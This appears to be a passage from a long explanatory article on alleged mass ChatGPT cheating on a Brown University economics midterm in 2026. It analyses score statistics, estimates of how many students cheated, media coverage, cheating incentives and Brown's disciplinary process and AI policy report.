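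The averages therefore do not prove Serrano's claim. But the innocent explanation works only if the class was good and several separate causes were large at once. A weak class would have needed far more than 14 points of help in March. Extra time should also have helped students find the simple proof, or several different proofs, rather than the contrived one that ChatGPT produced. Nor does the innocent explanation show why students with perfect midterms in particular would leave.

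Cheating explains the high midterm scores. It doesn't by itself explain why scores on the final were worse than on any earlier final, since students who cheated in March could still have been as capable as those of earlier years. Most likely, many students used ChatGPT on the midterm, and many of those students were also weaker or had learned less than Serrano's usual students.

### What the critics and defenders added

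The biologist P. Z. Myers, who writes the blog Pharyngula, called the test Serrano set his class a "phony deal" because Serrano should have known that supervised scores would come nowhere near the midterm's. Myers is right that the class's failure to match 96 proves very little, since an ordinary honest class would have failed too. The size of the drop does count as evidence, because the competing explanations predict drops of different sizes.

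Myers does not doubt that students cheated. His own students' exam scores had shot up when the pandemic forced him to test online, and he drew the same conclusion as Serrano. But that experience also shows that a gap between home and classroom scores in 2026 does not prove that students used ChatGPT, since notes, textbooks and friends can also raise marks on an unsupervised exam. The evidence for ChatGPT comes from the wording and reasoning of the answers.

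A commenter on Why Evolution Is True calculated the correlation between the midterm and final scores rather than judging the chart by eye. A correlation of 1 means that the midterm predicts the final perfectly, and 0 means that it does not help at all. The correlation was essentially zero across all the students, but it rose to 0.38 when the commenter left out two low scores and everyone with 100 on the midterm.

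The missing correlation does not prove that the midterm scores were fake. With so many students tied at 100, the midterm would have predicted little even if everyone had been honest. Extra time could have brought both good and excellent students up to 100. The 0.38 correlation is not much more reliable, because it is based on fewer than 40 students, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from below 0.1 to above 0.6. The correlations are consistent with Serrano's account but add little support for it.

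### How many students cheated

Suppose we knew what the cheaters averaged on the midterm and what the honest students averaged. The class average would then tell us how many of each there were. If *c* is the cheaters' average and *h* the honest students' average, the share who cheated is

(96 − *h*) / (*c* − *h*)

With *c* = 98 and *h* = 80, this is 16/18, or 89%. Raising the honest average to 90 gives 6/8, or 75%. The table gives other combinations. All its averages are assumed for illustration, since nobody knows the real ones.

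| Honest students' average | Share if cheaters averaged 98 | Share if cheaters averaged 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 93% (80 students) | 87% (75 students) |
| 80 | 89% (76 students) | 80% (69 students) |
| 90 | 75% (about 65 students) | 60% (52 students) |
| 93 | 60% (52 students) | 43% (37 students) |

The estimated share of students who cheated ranges from less than half the class to nearly all of it, depending mostly on how well an honest student would have done with eleven hours, which nobody measured. Rounding also affects the estimate. If cheaters averaged 98 and honest students averaged 90, a class average of 95.5 would mean that 69% cheated, while 96.5 would mean 81%, and newspapers would report both as about 96.

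Pascual reported that Serrano had "conclusive evidence" that at least 50 students cheated, which is 58% of the class. The article gives no basis for the number. The Next Web's *‘We cannot choose to become idiots’* attributes it to Serrano's own count but doesn't explain what he counted. The OECD's *AI-Driven Cheating Scandal Uncovered at Brown University* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, later presented it as a fact that Serrano had "uncovered".

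Serrano may have reached 50 by counting the exams that contained ChatGPT's proof or other suspicious passages. Gioino writes that the convoluted reasoning appeared in "dozens" of exams, which could mean 50. Or he may have added the 27 students who left to those who stayed and had scored 100 on the midterm. That total is 50 if 23 of the students who stayed had perfect midterms, as Topaz and Bahl found in the published scores, but 45 if the whole class had 40 perfect midterms, as most reports say. The match with 50 may be a coincidence. If Serrano did count this way, 50 would be a poor count of cheaters, because it would include any honest student who earned a perfect score or left out of fear.

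If exactly 50 students cheated and averaged 98, the other 36 must have averaged about 93 to bring the class average to 96. Earlier classes averaged 65 to 80 on easier exams, so 93 would be remarkably high for honest students. Either the extra time helped them enormously, or more than 50 students cheated. Pascual's figure of "at least" 50 allows for the second possibility.

The Korea Daily later reported that 53 students had admitted using AI. That figure is close to Serrano's minimum, and admissions are much better evidence than any calculation from averages. But by the same check, if those 53 averaged 98, the other 33 also averaged about 93, so some students may have cheated without confessing.

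Some readers of the chart made much higher estimates. TechSpot inferred that only two of the 59 students had probably done both exams without AI, one who went from 95.5 to 95 and one who went from 55 to 59. A Slashdot commenter estimated that about 85 of 89 students had cheated, using Pascual's mistaken figure for the class size. Both estimates assume that an honest student's score would hardly change. Yet entire classes may have fallen by 15 points in ordinary years, and a student who was careful at home in March could easily lose 20 or more in a three-hour exam, so a large fall does not prove cheating. Similar scores on the two exams are still some evidence of honesty.

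### From a class to a single student

A professor can be nearly certain that many students in a class cheated without being certain that any particular student did. The biologist Jerry Coyne, in Why Evolution Is True, called what happened cheating without hesitation, but accepted that Serrano could not fail students for an allegation he could not prove. Coyne asked how anyone could show that a particular student had used AI unless more than one student gave the same answer.

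Many students did give the same answer, so we can ask how much that would prove. Suppose for illustration that 50 of the 86 students cheated, and that the contrived proof by contradiction appeared in 60% of the cheaters' scripts and 10% of the honest ones. The two percentages are invented. Then:

- 30 of the 50 cheaters wrote the odd proof.
- 3.6 of the 36 honest students, on average, wrote it too.
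- Of the 33.6 students who wrote it, 30 had cheated, which is about 89%.

If Serrano had accused everyone who wrote the proof, three or four of the accused, about one in nine, would have been honest. He would also have missed 20 cheaters who wrote something else.

The calculation uses Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability given new evidence, which is easiest to apply to odds. Before we look at a student's script, the odds that the student cheated are 50 to 36. The unusual proof is six times as common among cheaters as among honest students, so we multiply the odds by six, which gives 300 to 36, or about 8 to 1.

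The result depends heavily on how often honest students write such a proof. If 2% do, about 98% of the accusations are right, but if 20% do, only 81% are. Serrano was sure that no human had written the argument, which amounts to assuming that almost no honest student would write it. He knows the material and the students' usual work far better than any outsider, but proof by contradiction is a standard method, and some students may use it whenever they are stuck.

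The starting odds matter just as much. The economists Steven Levitt and Ming-Jen Lin cite a survey of 8,000 college students in the United States and Canada, published in 2005, in which 11% admitted to copying from another student in an exam without that student's knowledge. In a class where one student in ten cheated, the same proof, with the same 60% and 10%, would point to a cheater only 40% of the time, and most accusations would be wrong. In ECON 1170, the evidence about the whole class makes each suspicious script stronger evidence of cheating, so part of the case against each student would rest on what classmates had done.

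A second clue can help. Suppose that the scores of 90% of cheaters and 30% of honest students fell by more than 30 points on the final (these figures are also invented). For a student who wrote the odd proof and also fell that far, the odds of cheating rise to 25 to 1, a probability of about 96%. But we can multiply the odds like this only if the two clues are unrelated among honest students, and they may not be. An honest student with a shaky grasp of the subject might write clumsy proofs and also do badly in a timed exam. For such students, the true chance of innocence would be higher than 4%.

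AI detectors would not have solved this problem. Sag thinks they can reveal something about a group but are so unreliable about individuals that he would rather toss a coin. In an earlier case, a Texas A&M professor accused an entire class of using ChatGPT on final assignments, and most of the students were later cleared (Fortune, 2023). Serrano had far better evidence than that professor, but he would have needed to be right about each of 50 students.

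### What would settle more

Much of the missing evidence is probably in the exam papers. Scores for each question would separate several of the rival explanations:

- If students ran out of time on the final, they should have done reasonably well on the questions they reached and left others blank. If they had never learned the material, they should have attempted questions and got them wrong.
- If the extra material caused the fall, students should still have done well in May on topics from before the midterm.
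- If the final was unusually hard, any question close to one from an earlier year would give a direct comparison with earlier students.

The most useful table would compare the final exam scores of students who wrote the contradiction proof with those of students who wrote the direct one, and it would not need to name anyone. If the two groups had similar midterm scores but only the first group's scores fell sharply on the final, it would be hard to attribute the drop to the exam, the time limit or the room.

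Testing two of the explanations requires data from outside the course. The students' earlier mathematics grades would show whether the class was weaker than its predecessors. Results from other supervised exams at Brown that spring would give some idea of the effect of anxiety. Sylvia Kuo's results would be useful because her exams change so little from year to year, and they could show whether the fall in scores she had noticed became steeper after December.

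Questioning the students would be better than any of this. The economist David Friedman argued in *AI and Exams* that Serrano could have asked students with suspiciously good midterms to explain some of their answers, and failed any who obviously couldn't. He acknowledged that this would have meant more work and that Brown might not have supported it. A Slashdot commenter suggested a three-minute oral test for every student, which would take a little over four hours for 86 students. Three minutes is short for a proof, and a nervous student may fail to explain an argument they really wrote. Still, a student who had found a long proof alone should be able to say why it begins by assuming the opposite of what it proves.

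Another commenter there proposed giving the same exam twice, first at home and then in class. Students who had solved the questions themselves would have an advantage the second time, so a large drop in score would be much harder to excuse than it was with two different exams. However, cheaters could memorise the answers in between unless the second exam was a surprise.

Any such test has to come quickly. The University of Rochester's *Addressing AI Misuse*, a guide for teachers, recommends meeting a student as soon as possible, because after only a few weeks students often claim to have forgotten the material or how they did the work. Serrano's final came about two months after the midterm.

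## June and July 2026: the "idiots" remarks and the public debate

News of the midterm seems to have stayed mostly within universities at first. On April 28, before Serrano had any results from the final, the UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026), a series of blog posts about higher education, relayed The Brown Daily Herald's report. Serrano took the case to a wider public in late June, when he had both sets of scores and was unhappy with the response from Brown's administrators.

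El País published Pascual's interview on June 28, with Serrano's warning that "academic integrity is at risk" in the headline. Before the end of June, the widely read economics blog Marginal Revolution shared the opening of the El País article in *AI cheating on math econ at Brown* (2026). Fortune published Gioino's article on June 29. The local news site GoLocalProv covered the case in *"Massive Cheating" in Brown University Class, Alleges Professor*, and on July 3 the conservative law blog Legal Insurrection published long extracts from the GoLocalProv article in *Brown University Prof Alleges Widespread Cheating With Help From AI* (2026). The Chronicle of Higher Education published its article on July 6 and Inside Higher Ed on July 8.

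The Inside Higher Ed article included the chart of 59 pairs of scores, which people could share as an image. Brendan Nyhan used it in a post on X, reproduced by Why Evolution Is True, to urge colleagues to stop setting exams and papers "not adapted to the current AI landscape". On Bluesky, Samantha Hancox-Li wrote that the entire class had been cheating, except "maybe two people".

Aftermath's *How AI Is Ruining Education, In One Handy Chart* (2026) quoted that post the same day. Riley MacLeod, who wrote the article, was a little more careful and thought a few other pairs of scores looked plausible. MacLeod also cheered on Student 22 as someone "in way over their head", although that student beat the class average on the final.

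Inside Higher Ed had written that Serrano "suspects" a majority of his class of cheating, while TechSpot wrote in its headline that his chart "exposes the scale" of AI cheating. In August, the chart's numbers appeared in Duke Kunshan University's *AI × Learning* (2026), which credited the investor Paul Graham's account with finding them. The university, a Chinese-American joint venture near Shanghai, drew a new chart comparing the two averages with those of earlier years, which the original did not show.

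By mid-July, headlines focused more on Brown than on its students. Serrano criticised the university in an opinion piece for The Free Press on Sunday, July 12, and Fox News published *Ivy League professor rips university for lackluster response to alleged mass AI cheating* (2026) the next day. The Boston talk radio station WRKO followed on July 14 with *Ivy League Professor Slams University Over AI Cheating Scandal Response* (2026). By July 16, the Washington Post had published an article by Svrluga. Serrano told her that hundreds of people at all kinds of schools had contacted him after the El País interview, and that most confirmed his belief that concern about AI in the classroom is widespread. People who agree with a complaint are more likely to respond to it, so these responses don't show how common the problem is.

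### The "biggest known scandal" claim

Pascual wrote that the case was the biggest known scandal at Brown and in the Ivy League, the group of eight private universities that includes Brown. Marginal Revolution and Friedman both quoted the sentence. The claim is wrong if it covers all cheating, because Harvard had a larger case in 2012.

That case also began with a take-home exam, the final in the course "Introduction to Congress". Students could use books, notes and the internet, but could not discuss the questions with each other. In August 2012, Harvard announced that it was investigating about 125 of the 279 students in the course for possible collaboration or plagiarism. The following February, the dean Michael D. Smith wrote that in somewhat more than half of the cases, the student had to leave Harvard for a time. Newspapers put the number at about 70. Roughly half of the others received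 probation.

ECON 1170 had only 86 students, fewer than the 125 suspected at Harvard. Pascual's own figure for Brown was at least 50, and the 53 students who reportedly admitted using AI were fewer than the 70 or so whom Harvard sent away. Brown's case was larger only as a share of the class, with 58% suspected against 45% at Harvard. Harvard's disciplinary board had also examined its students one by one, whereas the figure of 50 came from Serrano.

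Gioino called the case the largest known "AI-assisted" cheating scandal in the Ivy League. She credited El País, although Pascual's claim had not been limited to AI. Her version is easier to defend, since Harvard's case came a decade before ChatGPT. It still depends heavily on the word "known", because Serrano could compare two sets of scores and was willing to talk to reporters. Other professors who suspect as much cheating may have no second exam to compare, or may let the matter drop, as Amalia Culiuc did in her applied mathematics courses. The OECD's database entry repeats the narrower claim as fact.

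### The two "idiots" remarks

Serrano used the word "idiots" in two interviews to make slightly different points. Speaking to Gioino about work, he said that if workers simply leave their jobs to an AI agent, "that's inscribing a world in which humanity has chosen to become idiots", and added, "We stop thinking." ("Inscribing" is probably a slip or a mishearing of "describing".)

Serrano was talking about honesty when he spoke to Inside Higher Ed. The Next Web quotes him as saying that we cannot afford a society in which many of "our best young minds think that cheating is okay". He said that such a society declines and fails, and added, "We cannot choose to become idiots." Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, prints an ellipsis before that sentence, so he may have said something in between.

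The first remark is conditional, and the second is an appeal to avoid something that has not yet happened. Neither calls his students idiots. Fortune's editors put "Humanity has chosen to become idiots" at the top of the article without the "if", which turned a warning about a possible future into a judgement on the present. The Next Web quoted its sentence in full, but followed it in the headline with "a Brown professor's proof of mass AI cheating". A reader who saw only that headline would think he was calling his students idiots.

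Alberto Romero, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, quoted the second remark correctly and deliberately went further. He agreed with Serrano about where a society of cheaters ends up, but objected that most of Serrano's students were "already idiots". He thought they were clever enough to cheat with AI but too dim to see what would happen when everyone did.

### Effort, thinking and the value of a Brown degree

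Serrano thinks that people learn to think critically by working through problems they find hard, and a student who hands the problem to a chatbot misses that learning. Such a student has nothing to offer an employer who could ask the chatbot the same question. Serrano presumably had this in mind when he called such students "completely irrelevant".

In an essay for the New York Times, Theo Baker, who had just graduated from Stanford, described classmates who routinely used AI to get through their coursework. In Gioino's summary, Baker portrayed a culture of students who had come for the credential. Serrano called it "very naive" to think that the degree matters more than the learning. He said the Brown label would keep its value "for a while", but if Brown went on producing mediocre graduates, "sooner or later the market is going to find out".

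Economists would call the degree a signal that employers use to judge a quality they can't observe directly. Suppose, using invented figures, that a graduate who learned the material is worth $100,000 a year to an employer and one who didn't is worth $60,000. If employers can't tell the two apart, they will pay every graduate about the average. When one graduate in ten has learned little, the average is $96,000. When half have learned little, it is $80,000, and a graduate who learned the material loses $20,000 a year because of those classmates.

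The "for a while" matters because employers learn slowly. Students who cheat now benefit from the reputation of earlier graduates, and much of the harm falls on later ones. A student who thinks only about the next few years might be right that the credential is enough for them.

The prediction also has weak points. Employers may value a Brown degree partly because Brown admitted the student, and cheating in an economics course doesn't affect that. If students at every other university cheat as much, a Brown degree need not lose value relative to other degrees, although employers would learn less from all of them. Nobody has yet shown that employers pay Brown graduates less because of AI.

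### The replies to Serrano

P. Z. Myers wrote in Pharyngula that a professor who sets an unsupervised exam should expect cheating. He did not punish students for the high scores on his own pandemic exams, because he "couldn't blame them for taking advantage of the system". He still gives weekly online quizzes, which make up less than 10% of the grade, but tells students to "cheat freely" and work through them together.

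Jerry Coyne replied in Why Evolution Is True that this amounts to telling students cheating is fine if they can get away with it. That criticism is unfair when applied to Myers's quizzes, because he has dropped the rule there and nobody has to break a promise. It is fairer when applied to what he wrote about the exams, because students in ECON 1170 had signed a pledge, and a poorly protected exam doesn't release them from it.

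Harvard's case supports the view that take-home exams invited cheating long before chatbots. But cheating in ECON 1170 was harder than in most courses. Its questions were new, so students could not simply copy answers from a book. Before chatbots, a cheat would have needed someone able to write new proofs, but now a chatbot can do it. Serrano now accepts Myers's practical conclusion, telling Gioino that the take-home exam is "a thing of the past", though he still blames the students who broke their word.

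Friedman questioned whether the rule against AI made sense. If exams exist to inform employers, he asked, why should employers want students tested without a tool they will have at work? Few people now object to an accountant using a calculator. Laurent Lessard, an engineering professor at Northeastern University who served on a task force on AI and assessment, told Svrluga that students will use AI "whether you know about it or not", so professors have to keep up with what it can do.

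The comparison with a calculator works best when the tool does one step and the person does the rest. Lessard himself said that AI could complete a semester-long college course in about two hours. If a chatbot can do an entire exam, an employer can learn nothing from it about the student who handed it in. Someone also has to notice when the chatbot is wrong or, as with the contradiction proof, needlessly roundabout, and it is hard to see how a student who has never written a proof could do that. MacLeod makes the related point in Aftermath that AI seems to have done the interesting work in this class, though people often promote it as a way to get rid of drudgery and leave such work to humans.

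Serrano told Gioino that he was sure there were appropriate uses of AI and that it could contribute to learning, provided universities were clear about the risks to academic integrity. That is close to Romero's proposal to embrace AI fully where it teaches and ban it fully where it lets students bypass learning. Serrano and Romero would still have to decide which uses belong in each group, because the same chatbot can explain a proof to a student and then write out that student's homework.

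Others blamed grades. Irene Zheng, a student, told The Brown Daily Herald that curves encourage cheating, speaking of economics courses in general. If Serrano had given As to the top 40% of the 86 students, there would have been only 34 As for at least 40 students with perfect midterm scores. The student who later got the top score on the final had 95.5 on the midterm, below the median of 98. In Romero's retelling, a student with a 95 ranks 41st, but a score below the median would rank lower than that.

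ECON 1170 had a fixed pass mark, so classmates' cheating could not have caused anyone to fail, though an A may have depended on rank. Abolishing curves would not end the competition, because students also compete for jobs and places in graduate school, as Lessard pointed out to Svrluga. They know that some of their rivals use AI.

Love Wallace, the associate dean who reviews cheating allegations, blames pressure rather than malice. Serrano had changed the exam format because of pressure on students, and he told Gioino that take-home exams make it "too easy for students to succumb to temptation". He spoke more harshly in class about students who "refuse to learn". Both descriptions may be accurate, since some students may have fallen behind and given in at the last minute, while others may have enrolled because the exams were at home and never meant to do the work.

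### When cheating pays

Serrano agreed with Pascual that AI gives students more incentive to cheat. A short calculation shows why, and it doesn't require anyone to be malicious. For a student who cares only about grades, cheating pays when

*G* > *p* × *L*

Here *G* is the gain from cheating, *p* is the chance of getting caught and *L* is the penalty, including the loss of anything the student gained.

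The midterm was apparently worth 30% of the course grade. The other numbers in this section are invented. Suppose a student would score 75 honestly and could score 95 with ChatGPT. The extra 20 points would add six points to the course grade. If the student thinks the penalty would be as bad as losing 60 points from that grade, a 5% chance of getting caught makes the expected penalty three points, which is less than the gain from cheating. At a 20% chance, the expected penalty is 12 points, which is more than the gain. The two are equal at 10%.

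Before chatbots, the student would also have had to find someone who could write the proofs and would keep quiet about it. If that trouble was equivalent to losing four points, the total downside at a 5% risk was seven points, more than the six-point gain. ChatGPT removes almost all of that trouble, so the gain now exceeds the downside, even though the penalty and the risk haven't changed. The student also saves hours of work, which the formula leaves out.

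A curve makes things worse, because one student's cheating affects everyone else. Suppose two equally good students are competing for a single A, which each values at ten points. If both are honest or both cheat, each has an even chance of the A, for an expected value of five points. If only one cheats, that student gets the A. Cheating carries the same expected penalty of three points as before. The table shows one student's expected points.

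| | The other student is honest | The other student cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Stay honest | 5 | 0 |
| Cheat | 10 − 3 = 7 | 5 − 3 = 2 |

Cheating is the better choice in both columns. If both students therefore cheat, each gets two points, when each would have had five if both had stayed honest. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An honest student whose rival cheats gets nothing. In *Beating AI in the Classroom*, the Princeton historian David Bell wrote that students who refrain from cheating face a "grossly unfair disadvantage".

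Romero calls the students' situation a tragedy of the commons, which is much the same problem with many players. Each student can gain by abusing the professor's trust, but once they all do, no student is trusted again. He is right, but he is wrong to conclude that students who had studied Serrano's subject would have behaved better. Even a student who understands the table perfectly gains by cheating, whatever the other student does. Serrano told Pascual that economists see reality as "a set of people responding to optimization problems with restrictions". By that standard, his students may each have made a sensible choice that left the class worse off.

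In this example, a student gains five points by cheating in either column, so cheating is no longer worthwhile once the expected penalty exceeds five points. A penalty of 60 points would deter cheating only if the chance of getting caught were more than about one in 12.

Conscience can have the same effect. If breaking a promise feels as bad to a student as losing four points, the first student's gain of six is less than the total loss of seven. Some students in ECON 1170 probably kept their word for reasons like this. But students who believe everyone else is cheating can come to feel less bound by their promise, and if they are graded on a curve, they also have more to lose by being honest.

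Pressure affects the other side of the formula, the gain from cheating. For a student close to failing, six extra points might decide whether they pass, and so be worth as much as 30. Cheating would then be worthwhile unless the chance of getting caught was above 50%. A student who panics may not weigh the risk at all. If Wallace is right about why students cheat, harsher penalties will do less than one might hope, and making cheating difficult would help more.

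The size of the penalty depends largely on the university, and Serrano doubted that Brown would be strict. He told Pascual that very wealthy families donate generously to the university, that their children often study there, and that such students "always get the benefit of the doubt". He said he had seen this on other occasions, but the interview includes no example. If students expected a penalty of 20 points instead of 60, the student with six points to gain would gain on average from cheating if the risk of being caught were below 30%.

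## How Brown University responded

Brown's standing procedure for cheating accusations deals with students one at a time, but Serrano's strongest evidence was about a whole class. That mismatch explains much of his quarrel with the university.

### How an Academic Code case proceeds

Brown University's rules on cheating are in *The Academic Code* (2022), whose text dates from 2012, a decade before ChatGPT. The code doesn't mention AI, but it covers the midterm because it lists "unauthorized assistance on take-home examinations" as a form of cheating. It also urges professors to avoid procedures that make such assistance easy to get.

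The Brown Daily Herald's *Guilty or not guilty* (2025), which came out a few months before the midterm, describes how officials apply the rules in practice. A case goes through these steps:

1. The instructor submits an allegation, now through an online form. For an exam, the instructor must supply copies of the exam, the specific grounds for the charge and an account of how the problem came to light.
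2. A dean screens the allegation. Love Wallace, who did this job in the spring, would first ask whether the behaviour, if it had really happened, would break the Code.
3. The dean tells the student about the allegation and offers a meeting. The student can give their side, and the dean may withdraw the allegation.
4. A student with no earlier violations can accept responsibility and skip the hearing. The instructor then chooses a penalty, from a warning to no credit for the course, and the student completes a project reflecting on what they did.
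5. Otherwise the case can go to a hearing before another dean and two professors from an elected pool of six. The student may dispute the evidence, call and question witnesses, and decline to answer, but has no right to a lawyer.
6. The panel decides whether the student more likely than not broke the Code. If it finds the evidence insufficient, nothing goes in the student's folder, but the committee keeps the papers in its confidential files.
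7. The student has five working days to appeal to the Dean of the College, normally only on the basis of new information or a serious procedural error.

The mildest penalty is a reprimand, after which the student repeats the work. The heavier penalties are loss of credit for the exercise or the course, suspension, dismissal and expulsion. Brown can also revoke a graduate's degree. The university normally informs the student's parents, and students must disclose any penalty when they apply to graduate or professional programmes.

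The Code's minimum penalty for most offences is loss of credit for the exercise. A student with 95 on the midterm, which was apparently worth 30% of the grade, would have lost 28.5 points out of 100. In the earlier example, a student stood to gain six points by using ChatGPT, so with a 28.5-point penalty, cheating would raise the expected grade unless the chance of getting caught was above about 21%. The mark on the student's record and the letter to their parents would further deter cheating.

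Wallace told the newspaper that 100 to 145 students go through the process each year, and that the number had stayed steady as AI spread. The number includes only cases that instructors report, and at least one instructor, Amalia Culiuc, had let obvious cases go, so cheating could have increased without changing it. If Serrano had reported 50 students at once, they would have equaled a third to a half of a normal year's cases.

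The committee also had no standard method for AI cases, according to Jonathan Pober, a physicist and former member. Wallace wrote that the committee looked mainly for evidence that the student had done the writing, rather than that a chatbot had. In a proof course, that evidence would include rough work. A student who had spent hours on the midterm might still have had pages of failed attempts in March, but probably not by the summer.

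### Serrano's complaint

Gioino reports that Serrano sent his evidence to the dean of the college and to Provost Doyle, and that neither replied at first. After he took the case to the Academic Code committee, he received a note describing the case as "a wake-up call". Serrano said Brown also told him to report each student separately, which he called ridiculous.

According to Gioino's article, published in late June, the provost had stayed completely silent. In other reports, it was Brown's president. Both accounts could be true if Serrano contacted both of them.

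Serrano was openly angry about Brown's response. He told Gioino that "silence is the worst treatment for this problem", and told Inside Higher Ed that Brown's leaders had been "meek" in their response, according to the excerpt in beSpacific. In an interview quoted by Legal Insurrection, he said that the cheating was terrible but that the university's reaction in some sense disappointed him more. According to WWNC, a North Carolina radio station, he said Brown would have done nothing if he had not gone public.

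Nobody can verify what Brown would have done without the publicity. Serrano sent his scores to the committee in May, and the El País interview appeared on June 28, so the university had at least four weeks to act before the case became news. Because the committee works in private, an outsider could not have known whether it was investigating slowly or not at all.

The officials also had reason to be careful, because the Dean of the College hears appeals from the committee and could hardly discuss a case's merits with the accuser and later judge it fairly. They could still have sent a short reply acknowledging the evidence and explaining where to send it.

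### Brown's statements and the case for individual hearings

After publication, Fortune added a statement from Brown's spokesman, Brian Clark, to Gioino's article. Clark said that AI had raised many questions for universities and that Brown was examining its academic codes with AI in mind. Meanwhile, he said, the elected, faculty-led committee would continue to investigate reported violations and decide on penalties, "as has been the case for decades". The sentences Gioino quotes do not mention ECON 1170.

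In mid-July, Svrluga reported that Brown was looking into what had happened in the class. Clark told her that the university treats every allegation "with the utmost seriousness". Neither he nor Svrluga said whether Brown was examining individual students or the whole course.

There is a good case for individual hearings, though Clark did not argue for them. If 50 of the 86 students cheated, any one of the 86 probably cheated, and a panel that relied on that share alone could find them all guilty, including the 36 who did not. Philosophers of law call this the gatecrasher paradox, after an imagined rodeo where most of the spectators got in without paying and the organiser sues a spectator at random. At an individual hearing, the panel can avoid that injustice by looking at the student's own work.

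Judging cases individually also allows for different degrees of guilt. One student may have had ChatGPT write the whole exam, while another may have asked it about a single question or copied from a friend.

Serrano's objection is practical. With two professors at each hearing, drawn from a pool of six, 50 hearings would mean about 17 for each professor. Serrano would also have had to document every case without knowing whether any would succeed. Professors who face that much work may report no one, which would make it safer for a student to cheat as part of a large group than alone. Aftermath similarly says that many schools have systems for single cases but not for mass cheating.

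The burden may have been smaller than it sounds, though. Much of the account would have been the same for every student, and the Code does not prohibit an instructor from attaching the same explanation to many reports. Serrano could also have started with the scripts that had the strongest evidence, and some students would probably have accepted responsibility without a hearing.

Another Brown economist had already handled a large case that way. In spring 2023, Alex Poterack saw students in ECON 1110, a microeconomics course, looking at each other's papers and talking during a crowded final exam. He filmed them on his phone and emailed the class to say that students who came forward would get no credit for the course and "that will be the end of it", but that he would report any others he had caught. Many confessed, including some he had not caught. Some students on the video did not confess,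 and he reported them to Wallace.

Poterack's offer worked partly because no student could be sure the video hadn't caught them. Serrano had no such recording, and a student who had used ChatGPT at home might have counted on the evidence being too weak. Still, with an offer like Poterack's, the instructor asks each student about their own conduct, whereas Serrano's offer in March made everyone's midterm depend on how the whole class did on the final.

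### The GAITL report

On July 7, nine days after the El País interview, Brown published its *Generative AI in Teaching and Learning (GAITL) Committee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026). Doyle had appointed the committee in March 2025, and its members delivered a full draft in February 2026, before the midterm on March 5, so the report was not an answer to Serrano, despite the timing. The members presented the draft to deans and faculty that spring and revised it in response to comments. They could have added the case then, but the final text doesn't mention it.

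#### What students and faculty told the committee

In October 2025, the committee collected opinions through an online form that it advertised around campus and that anyone could fill in. It did not run a proper survey, because Brown requires six months of planning for any survey that includes students. The main text gives 693 responses, but an appendix gives 697, which matches the breakdown of 147 undergraduates, 276 graduate and medical students, 105 faculty and 169 other staff.

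Among those who responded, 56% of undergraduates and 67% of graduate and medical students said they used AI at least weekly for some purpose. Only 4% of undergraduates said they had used it to write first drafts, while 42% had used it to explain solutions to difficult homework. These figures are self-reported in a university survey, and students who had cheated had little reason to say so.

Of the faculty who responded, 75% worried about cheating and 95% worried that students would learn less in the long run. Among undergraduates, 74% were concerned about cheating and 88% about learning.

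The committee warns that these percentages can't be taken to represent Brown as a whole, since people with strong views were more likely to respond. In his accompanying letter, Brown University's *GAITL Report and Next Steps for GenAI* (2026), Doyle wrote that "a large majority" of the students who responded were using AI to learn new concepts. According to the report, 41% of undergraduates and 54% of graduate and medical students did so at least weekly, so his claim could be right only if he was also counting less frequent users.

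#### The audit of syllabi

For firmer evidence about course rules, the committee examined nearly 3,000 syllabi from two academic years. Three master's students in data science did the work, using a copy of the language model DeepSeek to sort the policies into categories. They ran the model on local machines to keep the syllabi private.

| AI policy in the syllabus | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
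| None | 78% | 66% |
| No AI use | 9% | 14% |
| Some AI use | 11% | 19% |
| AI integrated into the course | 2% | 1% |
| Undetermined | 1% | 0% |

The audit avoids the form's main weakness because professors did not choose whether to take part. But it covers only the syllabi Brown had available, and the committee does not say how often the model sorted them incorrectly. Its coverage also ends a year before ECON 1170's take-home midterm, and the committee expected more syllabi to have a policy by then.

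Of the faculty who filled in the form, 81% said they had an AI policy, and 94% of those said it was in the syllabus. That is about 76% of respondents, compared with 34% in the audit of the previous year. Some professors had no doubt added a policy since, but the share across Brown is unlikely to have more than doubled in a few months, so policies were probably much more common among the volunteers who filled in the form than among other faculty.

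A missing AI policy can leave students unsure whether they may use a chatbot for an essay or problem set, but it is a poor excuse for using one on the ECON 1170 midterm. The exam was closed-book, and students had signed a pledge.

#### The six recommendations

The committee divided its recommendations into three phases. In the near term, Brown should

- publish basic rules on AI for the whole university, which departments and instructors can adapt
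- provide more AI tools through its own IT office, so that access depends less on what students can afford.

In the medium term, it should

- train faculty and staff in what AI can do and how to use it responsibly
- update the academic codes to cover AI.

In the long term, it should

- form a coalition with other universities to set standards for AI in teaching
- create a label for courses that teach students to understand and use AI critically.

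The committee's proposal for basic rules is the most relevant to Serrano's problem. It suggests starting from the help students may accept from other people. A student may be quizzed by a classmate before a test, so a chatbot may quiz them too. Paying a service to solve a problem on a take-home exam is "completely unacceptable", so getting the answer from ChatGPT is as well.

This makes the rule clearer but no easier to enforce. None of the six recommendations calls for supervised exams. The committee discusses handwritten and oral exams, which some experts favour, but objects that serious problem-solving often takes more than a few hours. Serrano had valued take-home exams for much the same reason.

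#### What the committee wrote about punishment

In the last of its ten guiding principles, "De-emphasize punishment", the committee advises Brown to avoid "highly restrictive and punitive rules" on AI, because no one can detect AI use with complete accuracy, norms are likely to change, and people will talk more openly if the discussion is not all about penalties.

Another principle is to ensure academic integrity, and the committee wants Brown to enforce "bright lines around misuse". It also wants the Academic Code committee to consider any written AI rules for a course when judging a case, and it opposes basing a case entirely on an AI detector. That limit is sensible, but it would not have affected Serrano's evidence.

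The argument from accuracy is weak, because the Code committee needs only to find a violation more likely than not in other kinds of cheating cases. Uncertainty is a good reason to examine each case carefully and avoid extreme penalties in doubtful ones, but it gives little reason for leniency when the evidence is good. Serrano told Gioino that universities need guardrails and, if those fail, must "be prepared to implement consequences".

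The point about openness has more merit. Studies that the committee reviewed suggest that punitive or unclear policies make students secretive and ashamed about using AI. A student who is afraid to ask whether a use is allowed may do it anyway and hide it. But this argument applies to cases where the rules are uncertain, and a closed-book exam clearly rules out asking a chatbot for the answers.

### The second phase

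Doyle then set up a larger committee, GAITL Phase 2, to work on the first recommendation. On Brown University's website, he promised examples of AI policies that instructors could adapt for the autumn, along with an interactive tool for exploring the options. According to the committee's charge, which Brown University (2026) also posted, the examples would range from a complete ban on AI to full use of it and would be ready by August 18.

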